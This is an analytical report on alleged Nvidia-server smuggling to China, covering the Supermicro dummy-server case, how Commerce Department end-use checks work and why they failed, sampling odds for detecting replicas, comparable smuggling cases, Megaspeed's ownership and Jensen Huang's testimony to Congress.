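Journalists made some of the same mistakes. The Stack's headline, *Super Micro exec arrested for inappropriate hairdryer use*, attributes the use of the hair dryer to Liaw. The article says the photographs show "staff", although Sun was a contractor and prosecutors call the other man a third-party broker. Gerut's article on the night of the arrests says the hair dryer was used before the replicas were "later used again" for the Commerce Department, but prosecutors say the relabelling took place after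 the August audit, in preparation for the December visit.

Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China when the defendants staged the replicas, and they describe the footage as showing two men working on replicas and boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* instead reported that workers moved the stickers from genuine servers to the replicas and then shipped the genuine ones to China. The stickers might still have come from real servers earlier.

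A policy brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives the wrong location for the dummy servers (FDD, 2026). It says the defendants staged them "in U.S. warehouses" ahead of customs inspections. The warehouses were Company-1's, and the replicas were meant to suggest that servers were still in Southeast Asia. The mistake hides much of the difficulty of inspection, because American officials can inspect a warehouse in California far more easily than one abroad.

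Prosecutors describe an attempt to make a replica traceable to a genuine sale, so attaching the labels was the important part. Constantin mentions only the attaching. Other reports shorten the episode to the removal of serial numbers, as Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* did in October. Removing a number makes goods harder to trace, which a smuggler might well want to do with a real server. In May, Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, wrote of "shipping labels", which would not have identified a particular server as a serial number does.

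Allegedly, the shipments to China contained real servers and the fakes stayed behind as stock. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed for the May article, called the result a "Potemkin warehouse", after the sham villages a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

### What Sun's guilty plea covers

No published report of Sun's October 2026 plea says he admitted moving the labels. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), which summarises the Reuters story, lists the four conspiracy counts but does not describe what he told the court. Tom's Hardware wrote that he had pleaded guilty to "the allegations against him", which overstates what his plea covers. The terms of his deal with prosecutors are not public.

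Sun must have admitted, or at least accepted, something specific, because a federal judge has to find a factual basis for a guilty plea before entering judgment on it. Judges also commonly ask defendants to say in their own words what they did. A transcript of the hearing or the plea papers might show whether Sun has confirmed the relabelling, the false name or the staging in August.

Sun admitted conspiring to defraud the United States. That count may concern the December visit, the most obvious government work in this case for him to have obstructed, but it could instead rest on false export paperwork. The obstruction of justice count might also concern the visit, or something later, such as an attempt to destroy messages once the investigation was under way. For now, the hair dryer episode remains an allegation, even against Sun.

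More may come out at Liaw's trial in March 2027. Prosecutors could play the footage there, and if Sun testifies, Liaw's lawyers can ask him what Liaw knew about the 2,107 units. Sun's sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Both sides usually file their accounts of a defendant's conduct before sentencing, though in a case with national security concerns the judge may let them keep parts sealed.

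## What an inspection can prove, and why these checks failed

Supermicro's auditors and the Commerce Department's officer both wanted to know whether Company-1 still had the servers it had bought. A warehouse visit cannot show that directly, because the visitor sees some boxes or machines on one day and has to infer the rest. The inference is sound only if the inspector is independent, the objects are working servers, each label belongs to the server it is on, the units on view represent the whole purchase, and they will still be there next month. If the indictment is right, none of these assumptions was safe at Company-1.

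### The assumptions behind a warehouse check

The first alleged failure was that the inspectors were not independent. Prosecutors say Chang arranged the "friendly" auditor in 2024, and Sun supplied the pictures for an auditor who was absent in August 2025. Pictures from the customer's side are little better as evidence than the customer's word. It would have been better for the compliance team to pick an auditor without involving anyone in sales, and for that auditor to go to the warehouses and take the photographs.

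Nobody has alleged that the BIS officer who came in December was not independent. But Sun allegedly gave the officer explanations under a false name, and a phone call to the law firm Sun claimed to work for might have exposed him.

The checks missed the dummy servers because they relied on the assumption that the objects were working machines. Opening a few units or switching them on would have tested that assumption. Even a working server might not be one that Company-1 bought, and after the alleged relabelling, the printed serial numbers could not show whether it was. A serial number stored in the server's electronics would have been much better evidence than one on a sticker.

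Sun allegedly reported a count of 2,107 units, but the number Company-1 should have had that August is not public. Counting the machines on the floor also doesn't show which ones are missing. Auditors can check for missing machines by picking serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's sales record and asking the customer to produce those specific machines, including any that are supposed to be running in a data centre.

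Finally, the results of even an honest inspection of real servers go out of date. The 2024 audit, even if it was accurate, would not have shown where the servers were by the following summer. Repeat visits at short notice would help, as would electricity bills from wherever the servers were supposed to be running. Technical means of checking a chip's location could serve the same purpose without a visit.

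### How the Commerce Department checks exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its visits end-use checks. A pre-license check takes place before the agency decides on a license application, and a post-shipment verification takes place after the goods have left. Officers can also verify shipments that needed no license, according to the bureau's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*. Company-1's purchases were therefore open to inspection even though no official had approved them in advance.

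The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports that might reach Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure for a check. An analyst searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions and proposes a check. The analyst then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and tries to get the invoice, shipping papers and a description or pictures of the goods from the exporter. An officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government.

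On site, the officer tries to confirm that the goods are accounted for and that the end user is using them as intended. The officer collects evidence, writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means full compliance, "unfavorable" means signs of a violation such as diversion, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check. A supervisor makes the final decision.

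The customer therefore usually knows that an officer is coming. Company-1's side evidently knew in December 2025, because Sun and Broker-1 allegedly changed the labels to prepare for the visit. BIS could not easily have inspected without warning, because American officers cannot search a warehouse in another country without the consent of the host government and the company.

BIS can punish a refusal, though. Under a policy of October 2022, if a host government delays a check for too long, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy, and then on the Entity List, which usually means that sales to it need a licence that is likely to be refused. Axelrod (2023), who wrote the policy as head of export enforcement at BIS, described it to Congress. In 2023 BIS put 63 parties on the Unverified List, including 31 in China that were listed because nobody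 had scheduled their checks in time, according to Kurland (2024). The policy is meant to deter delay, and does not entitle an officer to arrive unannounced or switch on a customer's equipment.

A favorable rating requires no follow-up, so if a company deceives the officers, the check ends there. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 544 ended with a favorable rating, 38 with an unfavorable one and 94 unverified. Fewer than 6% found signs of a violation. BIS cited the nearly 20% that were not favorable as proof that its checks work, but most of those were visits that officers could not complete. The figures can't show how many of the 544 favorable visits were staged.

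A reviewer with more technical knowledge than the officer might notice something odd in the officer's photographs, but supervisors often had little to examine. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 of the Russia and Belarus checks and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in BIS's case system. Analysts later produced documents for 79 of those 111, but they could not find even the trip report for seven checks.

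Analysts were also inconsistent in choosing which shipments to check. One looked at the past 12 months, and another went back as far as five years. Checking a five-year-old sale is too late for AI servers that can reach China in weeks, though it might still catch a dishonest buyer. In the Supermicro case, the officer visited about seven months after the alleged shipments of spring 2025.

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), looked at exports to China and Hong Kong. Over five fiscal years, BIS had selected 642 of the more than nine million exports there for verification. Ninety-nine of those cases were still open, and in 23 of them nobody had carried out the visit. Managers learned of this only from the auditors. Better record-keeping on China would not have exposed Company-1, whose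 paperwork gave a destination in Southeast Asia, but BIS was responsible for checking exports to both places.

### Officers, visits and money

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 were post-shipment verifications. The year before, it completed just over 1,440 checks in 60 countries, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025).

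Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the 2025 checks. The programme's web page lists eleven of them and an analyst in Ottawa. The table shows the countries whose trade rules each office summarises for exporters, but an officer's territory may be wider.

| Post | Officers | Countries listed |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Frankfurt | 2 | EU members, Switzerland |
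| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Dubai | 1 | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
| Helsinki | 1 | None |
| Taipei | 1 | None |

BIS had one officer in Southeast Asia, the region through which much of the alleged smuggling passed. No office is listed as covering Thailand, Vietnam or Indonesia. BIS sends pairs of special agents from the United States to countries outside any officer's territory.

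The eleven officers averaged nearly 150 checks each in 2025, or about three a week, on top of travel, reports and meetings with local officials. An officer with that workload can look around a warehouse and compare some labels with a list, but would struggle to spend two days testing servers.

The number of officers seems to have grown since. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman, still spoke of "only 11" at a hearing in February 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* (2026). In July, Kessler (2026), who runs BIS, asked Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* for enough money to raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. According to Mondaq, the request covers 40 more export control officers, so the existing 25 are probably export control officers too, though that number may include posts BIS had not yet filled.

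Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million, and the agency asked for $450 million for 2027. Under that request, the enforcement unit's budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million, and its positions from 299 to 669. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February that the unit's resources were "spread thin". Kessler made the same complaint five months later, after the 2026 increase.

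### How many servers to test

The extra officers might not catch many more staged warehouses if they only made more visits of the same kind.

Suppose that a share *f* of the units in a warehouse is fake, and that testing a fake exposes it with probability *s*. A unit picked at random then has a probability of *fs* of revealing the fraud and 1 − *fs* of passing. If the tests are independent of one another, all *k* units pass with probability (1 − *fs*)^*k*, so the inspector finds the fraud with probability

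1 − (1 − *fs*)^*k*.

If half the units in a warehouse are fake and an inspector switches on five of them, a test that no replica can pass, then *f* is 0.5, *s* is 1, and the inspector has about a 97% chance of finding the fraud. In another warehouse every unit is fake, but the inspector only looks at boxes and labels and has a 2% chance of noticing anything wrong with each one. After five units, the chance of finding the fraud is about 10%, even though the share of fakes is twice as high. The inspector would have to look at 172 units to reach 97%. The 2% is an invented figure, and a careful inspector might do better or worse.

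Those 172 looks would probably be worth far less than the formula suggests, because it treats each one as a fresh chance. Replicas made to the same design tend to have the same flaws. An inspector who can't tell the first from a real server probably can't tell the hundredth either. In the extreme case, the inspector either can recognise that design, with probability *s*, or cannot. The chance of finding the fraud is then

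*s* × (1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*).

If every unit is fake, this is just *s*, however many the inspector looks at. Inspecting all 2,107 units from the August audit would then give a 2% chance of discovery, whereas the first formula gives near certainty. The real chance would be somewhere in between, since one replica may have a crooked label or a badly fitted panel that the others don't. But a count of thousands of units should be much less reassuring than it sounds.

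Sample size matters more when a fraud is small. If 5% of the units were fake and the test were perfect, testing five units would expose the fraud only 23% of the time, and the inspector would need to test 59 to reach 95%. Prosecutors describe a much larger fraud at Company-1, where a good test on a handful of servers would very likely have exposed it. The inspector would have had to choose the servers, because these odds don't apply to units that the customer picks.

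The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying an arbitrary number would push officers to rush. The office replied that BIS already sets annual targets for checks and asked it to reconsider. BIS was right that hurried visits are a poor use of officers, but it gave no standard for a thorough visit, and without one it is hard to say how many officers the agency needs.

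### Printed and electronic serial numbers

A server's motherboard normally carries a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets technicians monitor the machine remotely. It usually stores serial numbers for the server or its main board. Each of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also has its own serial number, which an operator can read with Nvidia's standard software. A replica without GPUs would have no GPU serial numbers to read. If the manufacturer recorded which GPUs it put in which server, an inspector who switched on an eight-GPU machine could compare at least nine serial numbers with the sales record.

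Switching a server on also shows that it works. A short test calculation would confirm how many GPUs it has and roughly how fast they are, which checking labels cannot do. Stored numbers can be tampered with, but that takes far more skill than moving a label. Nvidia's newer chips, from the H100 on, can also respond to a challenge with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The signature is evidence that the chip is genuine, whereas a number alone might have been copied.

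None of this would show the inspector who was using the server. A Chinese company might be renting a server in Malaysia, which is legal.

Inspecting these servers is difficult in practice. Eight-GPU servers often weigh more than 100 kilograms, and some need liquid cooling. An ordinary warehouse may not have the power to run even a few of them at full load. A customer could reasonably object to strangers unpacking expensive new equipment or logging in to a machine that holds its clients' data. Export control officers are law enforcement agents, so they would probably need an engineer with them.

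An inspector can do easier tests, such as opening a case to check for GPUs, which would expose a hollow replica in minutes. The management controller in most servers runs on standby power, so reading its numbers takes much less electricity than running the GPUs. For a full test, the customer could move a few servers, chosen by the inspector, to a data centre with enough power and cooling.

Servers may sit in boxes for ordinary reasons, such as a data centre opening late or a buyer ordering early because it expects a shortage. But AI hardware loses value quickly as newer chips come out, so a company storing hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of it should be able to say when and where it will run. If that company also refuses to let anyone test five machines, the refusal is another reason for suspicion. BIS could rate the check unverified, and Supermicro could have stopped shipping.

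### Whether sellers can police their customers

Supermicro was better placed than BIS to run such a test because it had the sales records and the engineers, and Company-1 wanted more servers from it. But it also had about $2.5 billion in sales to lose.

FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) calls the case "a clear failure of industry self-policing" and recommends stronger laws on how sellers vet their customers. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* criticizes the controls more broadly for depending almost entirely on what the buyer declares and on the honesty of everyone further down the chain. It argues that "the honour system has limits" when a lie is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

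Incentives inside the company are part of the problem. At a briefing on 16 April 2026, China specialists Craig Singleton and Ryan Fedasiuk argued that insiders have too little reason to report violations and that fines are often just a cost of doing business, according to FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026). FDD Action, the lobbying affiliate of the think tank FDD, supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would reward people who report smuggling. A large enough reward might have tempted one of the many people Sun allegedly wanted for the August staging to report it.

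The point about fines is weaker for a case of this size. Peters told Congress that the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. If a seller makes a 10% profit on its sales, paying the maximum on one sale in twenty would wipe out the profit on all twenty. The cap therefore looks high enough to deter a large seller that expects to get caught. Peters wanted it raised to at least four times the value of the transaction, which would halve the detection rate needed to wipe out the profit. Better detection would have the same deterrent effect and would also stop some of the shipments.

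Supermicro's compliance team noticed Company-1, held shipments and began an audit in late 2024, about a year before the BIS officer's visit. On the public record, the company's own staff were suspicious before the government was. Their checks failed later, when people in sales allegedly got the holds lifted and helped stage the audits. This suggests the team needed more authority, so that nobody who profits from a sale could release it or choose the auditor. CRN reported that the day after the indictment became public, Supermicro made DeAnna Luna, its head of trade compliance since 2024, acting chief compliance officer. The promotion will help if she can now refuse someone as senior as Liaw was.

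Nvidia responded to the indictment by saying that diversion is "a losing proposition" because the company gives diverted systems no service or support, and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective". Losing support must be a serious problem for a buyer with thousands of complicated machines, but it evidently did not deter whoever allegedly took $510 million worth of servers within a few weeks. Withholding support also punishes the final user without helping anyone identify them.

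Nvidia said the charges in a separate smuggling case showed that its "due diligence process works well", because the would-be smugglers had tried and failed to get GPUs from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. This is fair evidence that a seller can turn suspicious buyers away, but it doesn't show how many got through. A buyer refused by Nvidia can still try a server maker, and Company-1 bought its GPUs inside Supermicro's machines.

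The case did end in arrests, and BIS helped lead the investigation. The prospect of 20 years in prison may deter other executives more than any fine on their employer. But the arrests came about ten months after the alleged shipments of spring 2025. What first led investigators to Company-1 is not public. If it was a tip or a file from Supermicro's compliance staff, the argument for self-policing would look much stronger.

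Supermicro's investigation of itself did not convince everyone. After the August announcement, Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Fortune (2026), "They basically said, 'nothing to see here.'"

Even with 65 officers abroad, the government could not test every large customer's servers, so sellers will have to keep doing much of the checking. A seller could pay for the checks without controlling them if an outside firm chose the machines, tested them and reported to the seller's independent directors and to BIS. Listed companies already pay outside accountants to check their books on similar terms, and those accountants can resign, as EY did at Supermicro in 2024, saying it could no longer rely on what management told it.

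## How other chip smuggling cases compare

The false buyer in Southeast Asia is the most common part of the alleged Supermicro scheme. Prosecutors describe some version of it in nearly every AI chip case they have brought since 2025. But they have not described dummy servers or charged an executive of the manufacturer in any of the other cases.

In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The six are probably the American cases in the table, which involve at least 15 defendants. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is separate.

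| Case | What was mainly hidden | Alleged scale | Latest announced status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Destination and buyer | At least $510 million of servers | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; Liaw awaits trial; Chang at large |
| Houston | Goods | At least $60 million of GPUs bought; a further $30 million detained | One guilty plea, October 2025; Yuan charged, November 2025 |
| Florida | Destination and buyer | 400 GPUs shipped; two more shipments stopped | Four people indicted, November 2025 |
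| California (ALX Solutions) | Destination | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Georgia | Buyer | 1,250 servers sought, none delivered | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Greg Lui | Destination and buyer | More than $300 million of servers | Indicted, September 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Possibly the owner | Unknown | Under criminal investigation; on the Entity List since November 2026 |

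Some of these announcements are more than a year old, and defendants in the older cases may since have pleaded guilty or gone to trial. Everyone in the table is presumed innocent except the two who pleaded guilty.

### Real GPUs under a false brand

In the Houston case, smugglers allegedly used labels to hide real hardware. On 12 May 2025 an undercover agent spent about an hour in a New Jersey warehouse, watching two men work on Nvidia baseboards, the boards that hold a server's GPUs. Fox (2025), the BIS agent who swore the *Criminal Complaint*, wrote that the men were removing or covering Nvidia's labels and sticking on new ones that read "SANDKYAN". They had brought pages of preprinted stickers with new barcodes. One of them said the change was for "export purposes", then said they should probably not discuss it. Investigators found no sign of a company called Sandkyan, and export papers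 for related shipments described the goods as adapters.

The Sandkyan labels were meant to make valuable GPUs look like ordinary components, so that people who weren't looking for AI hardware would ignore them. By contrast, a replica like those at Company-1 has to fool someone who is looking for it. Powering up the equipment would expose either deception, but customs officers can't do that to every crate of adapters.

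The Houston scheme also relied on false buyers and destinations. Fox alleges that a Hong Kong logistics company obtained the GPUs through intermediaries, who claimed the customers were in the United States or places such as Taiwan and Thailand. A Houston company bought at least $60 million worth, and shipping records show its GPUs reached China through Singapore and Malaysia. The man behind that company appears to be Alan Hao Hsu. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling.

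BIS took the relabelled goods away on 13 May. The people expecting the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and offered him $1 million to return them if their own inspectors could see them first. On 27 May six inspectors opened every box and checked the contents against photographs and a list that included 91 H200 baseboards and 43 A100 modules. The next day BIS openly detained the goods, which were worth about $30.3 million.

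The alleged smugglers, who had a million dollars at stake, thus did a much better inspection than Supermicro's auditors allegedly did at Company-1. They sent their own people, who opened all the boxes and knew what the contents should look like.

Benlin Yuan, president of a Virginia IT company with a parent company in Beijing, allegedly organised the inspectors. Fox dates his involvement from 21 May, after the relabelling in New Jersey. Yuan allegedly told an employee not to put false labels on another 85 GPUs at his offices because doing so could cause problems. The employee, who was secretly cooperating with investigators, removed the Nvidia labels and gave them to agents.

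Yuan and his associates also allegedly discussed what paperwork to show BIS. One document in their group chat described a Colorado company in the chain as a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny, and suggested building it a simple website. Yuan warned that the changes to the records would be obvious. Like the false leases in the Supermicro case, these documents would have supported a story about the buyer, but in Yuan's case the alleged smugglers were preparing them when BIS already held the goods.

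Investigators made progress mainly because people talked to them. A logistics company representative told them about the pallets in New Jersey, and Yuan's employee told them about the GPUs in Virginia.

### False destinations and stand-in buyers

Four other cases mainly involve lies about who was buying the hardware or where it was going. In the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li, Brian Raymond and Jing Chen used a Tampa company called Janford Realtor as a front. Ho and Li owned the company, which never took part in a property deal. Raymond allegedly supplied GPUs through his electronics company in Alabama.

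The group allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Prosecutors also traced more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

Unlike Company-1, Janford was an American front. A sale from Alabama to Florida is not an export, so the supplier did not have to declare a foreign customer. An honest supplier might still have questioned why an estate agent needed AI chips, but prosecutors say Raymond was part of the conspiracy.

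The California case concerns ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte run by Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang. They set it up shortly after the first licence requirements took effect in 2022. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025), it made at least 21 shipments to freight and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The payments came from firms in Hong Kong and China rather than from the companies receiving the goods, and included $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

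A freight company can't be the end user, so the paperwork should have looked suspicious even before anyone checked the payments. Investigators also searched the defendants' phones and found messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia. One shipment in December 2024 allegedly carried a false label, so disguised goods are also part of this case.

Greg Lui's case is much larger. He owned EarthMade Computer, a technology supplier near Los Angeles, and agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and third countries to send servers to China. Kovar (2026) reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with documents naming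 acceptable end users. Lui is charged with smuggling, conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to launder money.

EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in about ten months of 2024, Kovar reported, citing the indictment. Shipping companies normally charge to move goods and don't pay for them. The money in the ALX case also came from an unexpected source, though there the supposed recipients paid nothing. Bank records would probably have revealed more than labels in both cases.

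FBI official Roman Rozhavsky said that Lui had sold the technology to "the Chinese government", but the opening summary of the charges in the same announcement mentions only China. Rozhavsky also went further than the surrounding figures when he described the Supermicro case, so it would be safer to wait for evidence of who received Lui's servers before concluding that the government did.

In the Georgia case, the seller's checks worked. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, claiming to act for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware maker. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million. The deal then failed, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged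 with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

When the seller began a compliance review, English asked it to copy in his alleged partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the email. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. English tried again in April 2024 with a second Thai company and an order for 500 servers, which also failed.

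The chipmaker was presumably Nvidia, which cited this failed purchase to defend its vetting. But Zheng, Kelly and English were not very careful. English wrote of some company materials, "I fake these weeks ago," and Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned customers in China. Company-1, by comparison, had warehouses, a record of large payments and, allegedly, a Supermicro co-founder who pressured compliance staff to allow the shipments.

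Only the Supermicro case involves dummy servers, perhaps because replicas are useful to a buyer who expects a visit, as Company-1 did. ALX and Janford had no comparable stock to display, and there is no sign that anyone planned an inspection.

### Megaspeed and the question of ownership

Megaspeed bought large quantities of Nvidia hardware and rented out computing power in Southeast Asia. It may have done everything its paperwork claimed, but if someone in China secretly controlled it, it was still a customer that should not have received the chips. No authority has found that it broke the export rules, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), and the company denies wrongdoing.

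The company began in 2015 as 7Road International and was given its present name in March 2023. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Cotton's office called it a spin-off of a Chinese government-owned cloud company, while Tom's Hardware traced it to a Chinese gaming business. Alice Huang controlled the company and was its chief executive.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries worldwide. About three weeks later, Alice Huang's holding company transferred Megaspeed to a new Singapore firm, Swiftdata. Four days after that, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) draws this sequence from reporting by *The New York Times*. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience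 running data centres. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it won a commitment from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips.

The timing is suspicious, but a company may lawfully change owners for regulatory reasons if the change is real. The rule concerned where a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, not the owner's nationality. Investigators therefore need to know who controlled Swiftdata. Alice Huang stayed on as chief executive until 2025, which suggests that the transfer changed little in practice, though founders often sell a company and stay to run it. Annabelle Liang reported in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026) that Swiftdata had moved its registered address to an interior design firm's premises in April 2026. Holding companies often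 have no office of their own, so the address is weak evidence of who controlled Swiftdata.

Alibaba's payments are also hard to interpret. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the deal told Reuters. It took some of their assets as security. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit (roughly $2 billion) at the end of 2024, reportedly pledged its entire business. The same person said such prepayments are common in the industry. Alibaba could lawfully rent chips abroad at the time, and a claim on equipment does not by itself make a customer its owner. But a company that gets most of its money from one customer may find it hard to refuse that customer's requests.

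The sales to Megaspeed could have been illegal even if an inspector had found every server it ever bought in its data centres, working and with the right serial numbers. That would be good evidence that the hardware had not gone to China, but a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence even for servers that stayed in Malaysia. Share registers, loan agreements and messages between executives can show who owns a company, while better labels or a larger sample of servers cannot.

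The location of Megaspeed's hardware is also in dispute. Cotton's letter says US officials found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre, and Tom's Hardware reported that officials had noticed a gap between the company's imports and its disclosed data-centre capacity. A December 2025 news report republished by Crypto News Navigator said Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, although Blackwell products made up more than half of its imports. An Nvidia official said Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the warehouses held the rest of the GPUs.

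Nvidia said publicly in November 2025 that the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". In mid-December it said more cautiously that it had identified "substantially" all of the products, according to a copy of the same report on MEXC. Nobody has accused Megaspeed of staging replicas, but a warehouse visit offers little reassurance unless the inspectors tested some of the hardware.

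Nvidia's answer is also odd because in November it was vouching for a customer it had stopped supplying five months earlier. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, according to the Department of Justice, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The two positions are compatible if the listing was only a precaution, but Nvidia's public statement would have given many readers a more favorable view of Megaspeed than Nvidia's own sales staff had.

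Deliveries continued after the listing. Import records cited in the December 2025 report show another batch of Blackwell hardware arriving the month before. McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, which had been one of its main suppliers. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. American companies could sell chips to Aivres without a licence because the sales were domestic. If Nvidia refuses to sell to a company, that company may still get chips from Nvidia's other customers unless they refuse too.

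On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other entities, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). This wording covers future risk and is not a finding of guilt. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said the company had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed said it did "legitimate and lawful business" and that Alice Huang had left in August 2025.

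Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations in server purchases. It covers Megaspeed and six people linked to the company. In November 2026 Singapore complained that it had received only "limited" help from the United States, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department. Ownership cases depend heavily on foreign records, so poor cooperation between the two governments could seriously weaken them.

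Four days after the listing, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) described a rack with Nvidia GB300 chips at a data centre in China. BIS had never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so the rack is strong evidence of smuggling if the report is accurate. The report does not show that Megaspeed supplied the rack.

### What Jensen Huang told Congress

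The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted, and Megaspeed said it complied with the law.

House lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reports that he said Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China" to the best of his knowledge. Later that day he accepted that smugglers had taken some Nvidia chips to China, but did not say whether Megaspeed was involved. Moolenaar said Huang had dropped his long-standing argument that chip smuggling was "fake news". As recently as May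 2025, Nvidia had dismissed as "tall tales" accounts of chips being smuggled in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters.

Huang repeated the admission in public two days later, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. McGuire reports that Huang said he became aware of possible smuggling around 2025. If Nvidia was the chipmaker in the Georgia case, its staff had failed to verify a suspicious buyer in February 2024, though Huang would not have learned from a failed purchase that other smugglers were succeeding.

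In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) stated his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. These statements could be true even if Nvidia ignored warning signs, and they don't cover chips that Nvidia sold to an honest customer who then resold them. McGuire says that under questioning Huang argued he could not be responsible for whom his customers sold to.

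That argument is somewhat persuasive, since Nvidia does not control every later sale. But its partners supplied Megaspeed, and Nvidia had made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. It could have asked much harder questions about Megaspeed's owners before doing so. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on national security and export controls.

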